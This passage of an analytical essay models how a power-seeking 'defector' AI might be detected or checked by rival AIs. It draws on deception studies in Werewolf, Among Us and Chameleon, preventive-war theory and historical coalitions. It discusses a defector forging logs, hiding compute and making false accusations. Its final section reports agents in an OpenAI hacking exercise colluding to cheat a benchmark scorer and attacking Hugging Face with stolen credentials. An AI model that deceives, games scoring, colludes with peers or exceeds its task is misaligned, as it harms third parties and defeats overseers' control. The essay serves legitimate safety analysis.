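Good deceivers also tell few outright lies that a rival could catch. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI impostors in the game Among Us preferred misleading, ambiguous statements to outright lies, and they became more evasive as suspicion grew. Evasiveness is an unreliable warning sign, though, because honest agents with something to protect are evasive too. In the games of Agarwal and colleagues, the seer, who secretly learns other players' roles, and the doctor, who secretly protects them, drew at least as much suspicion as the werewolves. A rival that secretly investigates a suspected defector could easily look like a conspirator itself.

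Hidden bids for power may be harder to detect outside games. Forethought warns that detecting secret loyalties could be very difficult when the developer has a large technological lead over its inspectors. Hidden loyalties could also pass from each generation of a company's AI to the next without any employee knowing. Even a rival with excellent access to logs would then see only good behavior from the defector.

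### Accusations

Some of the evidence will come from other rivals, who may gain from a competitor's downfall. Suppose a rival would accuse a real defector 80 per cent of the time and a harmless competitor 20 per cent of the time. Its accusation would raise a 5 per cent belief that the competitor is defecting to 17 per cent. If the chance of winning the competitor's customers tempts the rival to accuse harmless systems half the time, the belief would rise to only 8 per cent. Independent accusations from two rivals with the lower rate of false accusation would raise it to 46 per cent, but if both were repeating the same rumour, the second accusation would add hardly anything.

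The defector can also make accusations, and has more reason to than anyone. If it accuses its most dangerous rival first, it can make the rival's later warning look like revenge. It can also forge the logs that others would use to check the accusations, much as Agent-4 tampered with its own records in the AI Futures scenario. A false accusation works if it leaves the others unsure whom to fight, even if it convinces nobody that the rival is guilty.

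An honest accuser can reduce suspicion of itself by showing its evidence. Suspicion of the seer in the Werewolf games fell from 57 to 49 per cent once it revealed what it had learned. But disclosure also informs the defector. In Chameleon, another game that He and colleagues used, all the players but one know a secret word, and they have to find the one who doesn't without giving the word away. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never used the word as a clue, but while explaining whom they suspected and why, GPT-5-mini said it in 70 per cent of its games and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. Across all the models, a caught player guessed the word 63 per cent of the time when someone had said it and 15 per cent when nobody had. Similarly, a defector that learns which of its steps gave it away can avoid them next time.

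## When does a rival strike early, on suspicion alone?

A rival that waits for clear evidence of a threat may act too late, but striking early risks attacking an AI system that meant it no harm. Political scientists have studied early attacks mainly among states. Their models suggest that a state's growing power can provoke such an attack even if nobody expects that state to attack anyone.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, attributes such attacks to a commitment problem, in which the growing side cannot bind itself to an agreement that it will later have reason to break. The promise of 45 in Goldstein's example had this problem.

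In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, even if it never attacked them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he doubts it caused the war by itself.

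*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states racing towards superintelligence, and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before any state reaches it. Commitment problems between AI companies are usually mild, because courts enforce contracts and punish sabotage. They become serious if one system may soon be too powerful for a court to restrain.

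### The condition for a preventive attack

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a market. A payment that arrives one period later is worth only δ as much, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ). The growing side would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and the war costs the declining side a lump sum c. Fighting now is therefore worth

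(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

to the declining side. If it waits, the most the growing side can offer is the entire prize for this period. From the next period on, the growing side sets the terms and leaves its opponent only as much as a war would then be worth. So waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

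δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c.

With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02. If the growing side's chance of winning will rise from 0.30 to 0.60, the left-hand side is 0.24, so the declining side fights. Fighting is worth 5 to it, and waiting is worth at most 2.8. If the chance will rise only to 0.33, waiting can be worth 5.23, so there is no war. The declining side fights if the chance will rise above about 0.36.

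The condition depends on the two sides' strength, their patience and the losses war would cause, but not on what the growing side wants. A harmless system that grows as fast as a defector therefore meets it too.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition that guarantees conflict however the two sides bargain. The growing side will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise is everything beyond that. If both sides pay c in a war, Powell's condition becomes

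δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ²)c.

The right-hand side is now 0.38, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.60 no longer makes war certain. The chance would have to reach about 0.76. The two results differ because they assume different bargaining rules. In Fearon's version, the growing side makes all the demands and leaves the declining side with 2 after the shift. If the declining side could set the terms, it would keep 6, and waiting would be worth as much as 6.4. A defector that is overtaking its rivals will probably make the demands, so Fearon's lower threshold seems the better guide.

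The kind of damage a war does matters too. Fearon's cost is a single payment, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of prizes as δ approaches 1. Very patient rivals would then fight over almost any lasting rise in the other side's power. In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good. If both sides are very patient, a rise of Δ in the growing side's chance of winning leads to war when

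Δ(1 − d) > d.

A war that permanently destroyed a fifth of the prize would require a rise of more than 25 percentage points. AI systems therefore have more reason to stay at peace if fighting would wreck networks or data centres they all need than if they would lose only some money.

### Slow growth can be enough

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, and that the war may come only after a delay. The conditions above suggest that only sudden shifts are dangerous because they compare one period with the next.

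Extending Powell's condition over n periods shows why slow shifts can do this. The declining side can receive at most the whole prize until period n, and after that whatever the growing side could not get by fighting. If this total is less than the declining side could get by fighting now, peace fails. With the same lump costs as before, the condition is

δⁿpₙ − p₀ > (1 − δ)(1 + δⁿ)c,

where p₀ is the growing side's chance of winning now and pₙ its chance n periods later.

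We can apply the condition to a single rival from the ten-rival example, with each period lasting one month. With δ = 0.99, a prize of 1 per month is worth 100 in total, the same as the earlier loss L, and each side loses 8 by fighting. The defector would beat this rival with probability 33 per cent at month 0, 37 per cent at month 1 and 54 per cent at month 5. No single month's growth is enough to satisfy the condition. Over the first month, for example, the left-hand side is 0.04 and the right-hand side 0.16, so the two sides could still agree on terms. Over five months the left-hand side reaches 0.18, which satisfies the condition, so no terms are acceptable to both.

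This matters for compounding because each month's gain can look too small to fight over. A forecast of continued growth can also bring conflict much sooner. In the earlier example, a rival facing the same cost of 8 had no reason to act alone before month 12, because it was at first only 5 per cent sure that it faced a bid. Here the rival is sure only that the other system will keep growing, and peace already fails at month 0.

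The delay in Krainin's result is easiest to see when growth comes late. In an example using Fearon's version with δ = 0.9 and c = 2, everyone knows that the growing side's chance of winning will stay at 0.30 for three periods and then jump to 0.60. The declining side accepts peace in the first two periods and attacks in the third, just before the jump. Early peace therefore doesn't show that rivals have accepted a system's rise.

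Impatience makes such attacks less likely. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and a system's power grows by 10 per cent per period, the system's chance of winning never grows fast enough to offset the discount, so the rival never attacks.

### Could a growing system limit itself?

Growth that provokes an attack also hurts the growing side. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why that side wouldn't give up some of its future strength to avoid the attack. In his basic model, the two sides bargain over weapons and other sources of power as well as over the prize, and they never go to war, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The growing side doesn't have to promise restraint later, because it has already given up the power it would need to demand more.

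In the two-period example, a growing side that caps its later chance of winning at 0.35 avoids war. If the other side also loses 2 by fighting, the growing side keeps 5 under the cap but would expect only 1 from fighting now. So even a selfish system could prefer the cap.

States have sometimes limited their own military power. Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister, limited the rebuilding of the French navy to two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to limits on a fleet that was on course to overtake Britain's and destroyed ships it already had. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects trouble may never start the build-up.

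For an AI, a cap on chips is the nearest equivalent. Inspectors can count machines in a known data centre, and a government or a group of rivals could hold the power to switch them off. But better software also adds to a system's strength, and nobody can hand back an idea. Chadefaux concedes that knowledge and training are hard to give up, but replies that they count mostly in combination with material resources. He suggests that power might be something like

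MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ,

where M stands for material resources, I for immaterial ones, and a for the weight of the material ones. On this formula a cut in M can always offset a gain in I. If a is one half and a system's software becomes twice as good, it has to give up half its chips to stay where it was. If a is one quarter, it has to give up seven eighths of them. A fixed cap on chips would therefore have to tighten as software improved, and the inspectors would need to know how good the software had become.

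Verification could also fail because of machines nobody knows about. An AI can hide computing power more easily than a state can hide a warship, by renting it under another name or running copies on stolen machines. Even if an honest system opened all its records, it would struggle to prove that no such copies exist. Physical control of the largest data centres could still make a cap partly credible, because hidden machines might add too little to change the outcome. That depends on how much computing power a takeover needs, which is unknown.

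Several of Chadefaux's other exceptions fit AI companies well. A state may refuse to limit its power when the source of that power also provides benefits it wants, as economic growth does for China. An AI company likewise earns its income from computing power. A growing side that cares less about the future than its opponent does may not give up enough today to keep the peace. A new leader may abandon a limit that the previous one accepted, and the next version of an AI might do the same.

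Having many rivals makes self-restraint harder still. A system that gives up chips to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. In a stylised model with three players, Chadefaux finds that this can lead to war even when everyone is fully informed, and he argues that each further player adds to the loss. Accepting limits jointly, as the five signatories of the Washington treaty did, would reduce this problem, but all ten systems would then have to prove that they were complying.

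### Attacking a threat that isn't there

Self-restraint fails most obviously when the other side can't see it. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive war requires uncertainty. They observe that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear weapon, which takes time. If everyone could see the work under way, a stronger state could strike before the weapon was ready. The other state would know this and not start building, so there would be no war.

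We can use the earlier numbers to see why secrecy changes this. Suppose again that a war would reduce each side's payoff by 2. A growing side that builds openly provokes an attack and can expect 1 from the war. If it doesn't build, it keeps half of each prize, worth 5 in total. If it builds in secret and succeeds, it gets half the prize this period and four fifths from then on, worth 7.7 in total. Leaving aside the cost of building, it does better on average by trying to build in secret if the chance of provoking an attack is below about 40 per cent.

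The other side then has to decide how much suspicion is enough. If the programme is real, fighting is worth 5 to it and waiting at most 2.8. If there is no programme, the balance stays as it is and waiting can be worth 5.5. The declining side therefore attacks once it puts the chance of a real programme above

(5.5 − 5) / (5.5 − 2.8) ≈ 19%.

At exactly that level of suspicion, four in five of the rival's targets would have no secret programme. They could not prevent the attack by offering the entire prize for this period, or by denying that they had a programme, since a state with one would also deny it.

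Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Kocher, the Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing nuclear weapons, but he wasn't. Two critics disputed that the administration was uncertain. One, a reader of Kocher's article, replied that it had information from inside the Iraqi regime that there were no such weapons, and was only pretending to be uncertain. Kocher answered that officials might have suspected the source of being a double agent, or found other evidence more convincing. The other critic, the political scientist David Lake, objected that practically everyone in the administration was certain that the weapons programme existed. Another reader pointed out that some senior officials had wanted to attack Iraq since the late 1990s.

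The Iraq war is therefore a good example of a preventive attack on a threat that did not exist, though it may not show how states make careful decisions under uncertainty. A rival that already wants a competitor gone may likewise treat weak evidence as strong, and so may its developer.

Debs and Monteiro's argument is more reassuring about data centres than about software. Data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so rivals have time to object, but a software improvement may add a lot of power before anyone outside the company notices. Debs and Monteiro also regard ordinary economic growth as too gradual to cause preventive wars, and Kocher notes that the United States never treated the rapid growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s as a security threat. This seems to conflict with Krainin's result, though the examples may not be a fair test. Neither country chose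 to turn its wealth into military power, and one of Kocher's readers added that the United States had less to fear from democracies. Doubling every four months is also far faster than any national economy has grown.

Beyond single cases, there is some statistical support for the idea that states attack rivals they expect to grow stronger. Leaders act on the power they expect an opponent to have, but those expectations are hard to observe. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), the political scientists Bell and Johnson used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power as a substitute. They found that, in pairs of states, when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

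The test supports the theory for states, but it can't show that a particular war was a mistake, or separate fear of future attack from fear of a bad peace. It may also miss the most relevant shifts in power. Levy warns in *Preventive War* that the usual measures of national power capture gradual changes in armies and economies better than sudden ones, such as a technological breakthrough or a large arms purchase. And if Chadefaux is right that states avoid many dangerous build-ups, the shifts that do occur are an unusual sample.

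### How much evidence to demand

Rivals that expect to learn more can afford to be patient at first. In the ten-rival example, suppose all ten would act together. As before, they would lose 100 in total if a bid succeeded and 20 if they attacked a harmless system, leaving aside the losses in a real fight. Each month there is a one in ten chance that new evidence clears a harmless system. Let b be their belief that the system is a defector, and Δq the amount by which their chance of winning falls if they wait another month. Attacking now is better than waiting if

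b × Δq × 100 > (1 − b) × 0.1 × 20.

The left-hand side is the expected loss from giving a real defector another month, and the right-hand side is the expected saving from giving a harmless system another month to show that it is harmless.

| Month | Fall in chance of winning over the next month | Belief needed to attack now | Harmless systems hit per defector at that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 points | 70% | 0.4 |
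| 4 | 1.5 points | 57% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 44% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.7 points | 35% | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4.3 points | 32% | 2.2 |

The belief they need falls by half in a year, because each month of waiting does more harm than the last. In the earlier calculations the required belief rose over time, because those compared attacking with never attacking. By month 12 a lone rival may find that an attack is no longer worth the loss, but a united group still has a good chance of winning, so it mainly has to decide whether it can risk another month of investigation.

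Rivals that act on weaker evidence catch more defectors but also attack more harmless systems. Imagine a thousand fast-growing systems, of which 50 are defectors, and a test that gives each one a suspicion score. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless systems and on 2 for defectors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Rivals that attack only when they are at least 70 per cent sure a system is a defector would attack about 9 defectors and 2 harmless systems. At 35 per cent, they would attack about 22 defectors, still fewer than half, and 14 harmless systems. Lowering the threshold therefore more than doubles the number of defectors caught, but it increases the number of harmless systems attacked sevenfold.

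Better evidence would improve both numbers, and the rivals may have some by month 12. But attacks on innocent systems could make the evidence worse. If harmless developers learn that rapid growth invites sabotage, they have reason to hide their computing power and build defences, as a defector would. Levy notes that studies of preventive war mostly neglect the rising side, including whether it fears an attack or thinks of striking first, so there is little historical evidence about the size of this effect.

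Rivals need less evidence to act early if they would lose less by being wrong. If they could stop a defector just as well by temporarily cutting off its computing power, and a mistake would lose them only 5 instead of 20, a 37 per cent belief that the system is a defector would be enough at month 0. The cutoff would also do less damage to a harmless system, and rivals could restore its computing power if they were wrong, although a real defector might use the time to move elsewhere.

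### When there are many declining sides

Nearly all these models leave out free riding, because they have one declining side, which bears all the losses from an attack and keeps all the gains. Suppose that the declining side in the two-period example consists of ten equal rivals, and that any one of them could fight for all ten with the same chance of winning. Each rival's tenth of the expected prize from fighting now is worth 0.7, but the one that fights bears the full losses of 2 and ends up with −1.3. Waiting gives it 0.28, so it waits, even though the group would do better if it fought.

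Levy adds two reasons to expect fewer preventive attacks in a world of several great powers than in one with two. A declining state can hope to find allies later, and a state that strikes now may end up weaker relative to powers that stayed out. Both reasons seem to apply to AI rivals, although the hope of later allies may be false if the defector's power compounds.

In the two-period example, a rival would still attack alone if it held at least 48 per cent of the declining side's stake. The danger of an attack on suspicion alone is therefore greatest when one company or government has about as much to lose as all the others together. If ten rivals would share the losses equally, the same growth is more likely to leave each waiting for another to act.

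## Have coalitions stopped rising powers in time?

Coalitions of states have stopped some rising powers, usually late and after heavy losses, and have failed to stop others. They eventually defeated Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, but Qin, one of seven leading states in ancient China, conquered the other six.

| Rising power | Bid visible | Cheapest to stop | Rivals acted | What it then cost |
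|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–39 | 1933–35 | Up to March 1936 | September 1939 | A world war with tens of millions of deaths |
| France, 1803–15 | 1803–05 | 1805 | In turn from 1803, all together from August 1813 | Over a decade of war and several million deaths |
| Qin, 356–221 BC | Unmistakable by 284 BC | Before about 312 BC | Eight alliances, the last effective one in 247 BC | All six rivals lost their independence |

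The dates for when a power was easiest to stop are the most doubtful, since nobody can check how a war that never happened would have ended. If they are roughly right, Germany's rivals had a period when the danger was visible and resistance was still easy, while the danger from Qin became unmistakable almost thirty years after that period of easy resistance had ended.

### Germany, 1933 to 1939

Germany left the League of Nations in October 1933. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an air force, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had demilitarised. Only three battalions crossed the Rhine, and the army behind them had been expanding for just a year. French generals overestimated the force and told their ministers that resisting it would require general mobilisation. France would not act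 without Britain, which was unwilling to act.

The rivals could therefore see Germany growing, but they disagreed about what its growth meant. Levy considers Britain's belief that Germany's lead would be temporary critical to the policy of appeasement. If the lead was temporary, it made sense to wait, because British rearmament would improve the odds. France also worried most about the German army, while Britain worried most about German air power, so a few battalions on the French border probably alarmed Britain less than France.

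The political scientist Scott Silverstone adds that both governments doubted whether even a successful war in 1936 would leave them safer. Such a war might have divided their voters and produced a peace few people accepted as legitimate. Levy thinks this explanation needs more evidence. He also notes that elected leaders must answer for a war they start now, but can leave the losses from delay to their successors.

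By 1938 the problem had become *buck-passing*, the usual name for free riding among states that each want another to do the resisting. Germany annexed Austria in March and then demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia, but wanted British support. The Soviet Union had also promised, but only if France fought first. Britain had made no promise. At Munich in September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany have the region, including most of the Czech border fortifications. Poland and Hungary then took pieces of Czechoslovakia, although Germany would invade Poland within a year.

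The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, hoped that Hitler wanted only to bring Germans into one state. In the bystander model, a limited grievance like this persuades a possible next victim to stay out. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where few Germans lived, so a limited grievance could no longer explain its behaviour. About two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland, a commitment that years of German growth had not led it to make.

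Historians still argue over who gained from the eleven months between the Munich Agreement and the war. Britain built modern fighters and extended its radar chain, and it needed both in 1940. Germany acquired Czech tanks and arms factories. The coalition against Germany also shrank, because the Czech army no longer existed and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939. France fell within ten months of going to war.

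### France, 1803 to 1815

Napoleon's opponents were much readier to fight, but from 1803 until August 1813 the four other great powers were never all at war with France at once. Britain went to war in May 1803. Austria and Russia joined in 1805, while Prussia stayed neutral in the hope of gaining Hanover. France defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz that December, and Austria made peace. Prussia went to war the next year and lost most of its army within weeks. Russia made peace in 1807, and when Austria went to war again in 1809, Russia was officially on the French side.

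Park and Tegmark's formula gives some idea of how much this division reduced the chances of France's enemies. If France was as strong as Austria, Prussia and Russia together, the three would have had a 50 per cent chance of winning as a single force and a 33 per cent chance fighting one at a time. If France was twice as strong as all three together, the chances would have been 33 and 17 per cent. The model's assumption that a beaten side can recover fits France's enemies fairly well, since Prussia and Austria both rebuilt their armies and fought again.

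The political scientist Victoria Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares France with Qin and argues that France's opponents could recover in large part because France needed allies. About half of the 600,000 troops that Napoleon gathered against Russia in 1812 came from allied states. When Qin sent an army of the same size against the state of Chu, it raised every soldier from its own population, although France may have had more people than all the warring Chinese states combined. Allies can change sides, and a conqueror who may later need a defeated enemy as an ally has reason not to destroy its army. Britain could also borrow enough money to pay France's allies to defect.

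Hui thinks France was also easier to recognise as a threat. Its revolution introduced mass conscription and promotion by merit, both of which were rare in Europe, and this alarmed every other government. Qin's reforms, by contrast, were more thorough versions of ones its neighbours had already tried.

The last coalitions held for several reasons. Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, so the other powers had a realistic chance of winning. In 1813 they agreed to retreat from Napoleon himself and attack the armies under his marshals. In the Treaty of Chaumont, in March 1814, the four powers promised to keep 150,000 men each in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain promised the other three £5 million. Napoleon gave up his throne a month later. When he returned from exile in March 1815, the same powers renewed their promises within four weeks and defeated him in June. They could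 act quickly because they already knew the enemy and their representatives were meeting in Vienna.

It is unclear how much credit the coalitions deserve for Napoleon's defeat. The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion defeated him, not balancing by other states. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent eventually has to attack neutrals and friends, so overexpansion is part of the attempt. She concludes that neither overexpansion nor balancing is enough alone. Still, the coalitions had lost every time before 1812. If they needed Napoleon to march on Moscow, their victory depended on a mistake that a more patient conqueror might avoid.

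### Qin's conquest of China

Before Qin, the Chinese states had a good record of stopping one another. Hui describes how five earlier states, one of them in two periods, tried to dominate the rest over more than three centuries. Hostile alliances, internal quarrels and overexpansion ended every attempt. But a system of independent states ends the first time an attempt succeeds. Even if each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of failing, there would be a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven succeeded.

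From 356 BC Qin gave land to its registered male population, taxed nearly everything above subsistence, conscripted its men and replaced nobles with appointed officials. It had started 11 of 161 wars involving great powers before these reforms, and it started 51 of 95 afterwards. It took nearby territory first and used it as a base for further campaigns, so each conquest made the next easier.

For a long time, other states had better reasons to fear someone other than Qin. Qin had been weak for centuries and claimed it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers. Qi became the leading state in 341 BC, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Four years later, after Qin had helped turn the other states against Qi, an alliance crushed it. The coalition succeeded, but against the wrong target. Qin was then plainly the greatest threat, and several of the states that might have opposed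 it were already badly weakened.

Even so, the six rivals had 27 years between that point and 257 BC, when Qin held about half the territory in the system and they could no longer match it even together. Late recognition can't explain why they failed to unite during those years. Zhao still had a strong army, but in 279 BC it agreed to a peace that freed Qin to attack Chu. Qin then attacked Zhao in 262 BC. Over the whole period after the reforms, 27 of the 95 wars were among the six, and Qin's 51 wars met only eight allied responses.

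Qin also worked to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* (about 300 km) of land to abandon its alliance with Qi, but then handed over only six. During the war with Zhao, it bribed officials to have Zhao's best commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BC. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei beat Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king removed him, the alliance dissolved, and no later alliance was effective.

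Alliances beat Qin three times out of eight, whereas Qin won 92 per cent of the great-power wars it started. The comparison is rough, because states may have formed alliances mainly when their prospects were good. But the alliance that won in 247 BC did so ten years after the balance of resources had tipped in Qin's favour, and it was the only anti-Qin alliance with a unified command. Coordination seems to have made up for a good deal of lost strength while it lasted.

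The six states also failed to catch up by copying Qin. By the time they had the strongest reason to reform, most had lost too much land and too many men to do it. Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losers could not rebuild. In the 230s BC the minister Li Si warned his king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if Qin kept moving slowly. Qin switched to rapid conquest and took the six states one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

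### Muskets in New Zealand

Qin took more than a century to build a dangerous lead, but a new weapon can produce one much faster. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships brought muskets to Māori tribes on the northern coast of New Zealand. The armed tribes raided those further south and made captives produce food and flax, which they could trade for more muskets. The fighting lasted almost thirty years, and by some estimates the Māori population fell by more than a quarter.

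Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, explain these raids as preventive attacks by the stronger side. The northern tribes expected others to get muskets soon, and their advantage would then disappear. In Bas and Coe's model, an armed side is more likely to attack when

λ(p₁ − p₂)

is large compared with the damage that war would do to both sides. Here λ is the chance that the other side gets the weapon in the next period, p₁ is the armed side's chance of winning now, and p₂ is its chance once both sides have the weapon.

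Suppose a tribe with muskets would beat its neighbour 90 per cent of the time now, but only 50 per cent of the time once the neighbour has muskets too. The two compete for an income of 1 a year, each year's income is worth nine tenths as much as the previous year's, and a war would cost each side 0.05 a year from then on. Attacking now is worth 8.5 to the armed tribe. At best, peace gives it the whole income until its neighbour gets muskets and 0.55 a year afterwards. This is worth 10 if the neighbour will never get them, but only 6.3 if there is an even chance each year that it will. The armed tribe does better to attack if that chance is above about 6 per cent.

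If rivals use a delay to catch up with a defector, the defector may likewise attack sooner. Unarmed tribes also had little chance to organise in advance, because nobody could predict where the next ship would land.

The case offers only weak support for this reasoning. Bas and Coe use it to illustrate their model, and the raids could also have simpler explanations. Many tribes had old feuds, muskets made raiding easier, and potatoes, another European import, gave war parties food for long journeys. A tribe might have attacked a nearly defenceless enemy even if it had expected to keep its advantage forever.

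### How often do states balance?

A few famous cases can't show how often coalitions succeed. According to balance-of-power theory, they usually do. In its strong form, the theory is that no state dominates a system of independent states for long, because the others form alliances or build up their own strength whenever one threatens to. Scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so Europe's history is a poor test of it.

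*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight studies of other places and periods: the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A group of states counted as a system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account. A state counted as dominant if it controlled most of the system politically and militarily, even if some neighbours remained independent, as some did around the Roman Empire.

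The three editors counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. They classed a state that sided with that power against a local enemy as *bandwagoning*, or joining the stronger side. They also looked at whether threatened states strengthened themselves by copying the leading state's methods.

In the cases Kaufman and colleagues describe, one state repeatedly came to dominate. They offer several reasons why balancing might fail. First, distant states leave the work to those nearest the threat, and the nearest may submit because they would suffer first. Second, if several states are ambitious, nobody can be sure which is the most dangerous, and resisting the current leader may clear the way for the next. Third, powerful people inside a threatened state often block reforms that would strengthen it, because those reforms would hurt them.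 The destruction of Qi fits the second reason very well, and Munich fits the first.

They also discuss one reason Europe turned out differently. When states at its centre grew too strong, powers from its edges joined the contest, first Russia and later the United States. Much of Europe's success may therefore have depended on a supply of strong newcomers that the leading state had not yet had a chance to weaken. New AI systems could play the same part against a defector.

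Eight studies don't give a reliable success rate, especially since the editors chose several systems known mainly for the empires that ended them. Hui wrote the chapter on China, so it doesn't independently support her account of Qin. The book also counts how many decades various systems spent with one leading power, two, or several. This measures how common dominance was but not how often bids for it succeeded, because one successful bid can account for many decades of dominance.

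The project's results also appeared in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticised the article in the same journal in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009). Much of the disagreement about such evidence depends on what the theory is taken to predict. Qin and Rome count heavily against it if it predicts that no state will dominate, but they are compatible with it if it predicts only that a threat of domination pushes other states towards resistance, since many of the victims did resist.

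The political scientist Daniel Nexon takes roughly this view in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*. After reviewing four books, he concludes that the stronger versions of the theory don't fit the evidence, but he sees a case for keeping a weak version that doesn't predict the outcome. The hopeful argument about AI depends on a strong version, because a defector is deterred only if it expects to lose.

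### Why the record may mislead

Successful deterrence leaves little trace. Suppose a hundred rulers would like to dominate their neighbours, but eighty never try because they expect a coalition to form. If coalitions then defeat half of the remaining twenty, they appear to succeed only half the time, although they have prevented ninety of the hundred conquests. Historians can sometimes find a plan that a ruler abandoned, but a deterred ruler may never have made one. The record of coalitions could therefore be much better than these cases suggest.

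Warnings, by contrast, look clearer in hindsight. In 1936 nobody knew that Hitler would start a world war, and British leaders had other dangers to consider. We are also more likely to remember the threats that governments ignored than the ones they were right to tolerate. Officials in the Truman administration seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. Bas and Coe report that American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, and they suggest that Washington may have postponed the decision because it believed it had several more years. The United States detected a test in September 1949, and the chance to act was unexpectedly gone. Forty years of stalemate followed, without the Soviet domination that supporters of an attack had feared. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the opposite mistake from ignoring a real threat,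 because it targeted a weapons programme that did not exist.

Differences in speed are a further reason for caution in applying these cases to AI. Germany's rivals had more than six years between Hitler's appointment and the war, and still ran short of time. A defector that doubled its relative power every four months would grow more than 250,000-fold over six years, so its rivals could have far less time. But AI rivals might also negotiate a coalition in hours, where Napoleon's enemies needed months.

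Because AI systems can be copied, they could recover from defeat faster than states do. Prussia took more than six years to return to the fight after its defeat in 1806, but an AI system could restore itself from a backup as soon as it had machines to run on. This would help beaten rivals recover, but it would also make a defeated defector much harder to remove than Napoleon, whom the allies could exile to an island.

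A defecting AI could probably hide its growing power more easily than these states could. Qin could hide its intentions and bribe its enemies' ministers, but it couldn't hide an army of 600,000 men, and Hitler chose to announce his rearmament. Computing power is easier to hide than an army. However, an AI's developers may still be able to inspect its records or switch it off early in its bid for power, while no state in these cases had an owner who could do so.

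## What have AI agents done when their peers broke the rules?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the records show how other agents responded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

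Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board.

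The agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises can't be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was meant to find clues about the scorer, but it could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

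### Who joined and who held back

Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent quickly joined in, though some may have helped only briefly. The rest, about fifty at most, did not necessarily refuse to join, since a small fraction of the agents on the board carried on with their own exercises.

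These agents were not typical of those OpenAI had launched. They usually found the board because they had an impossible exercise and were already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never faced the choice, so nobody knows how many would have joined.

Most agents that joined hoped to gain something for themselves. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour. An AI model classified these motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

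Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials to explore them. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

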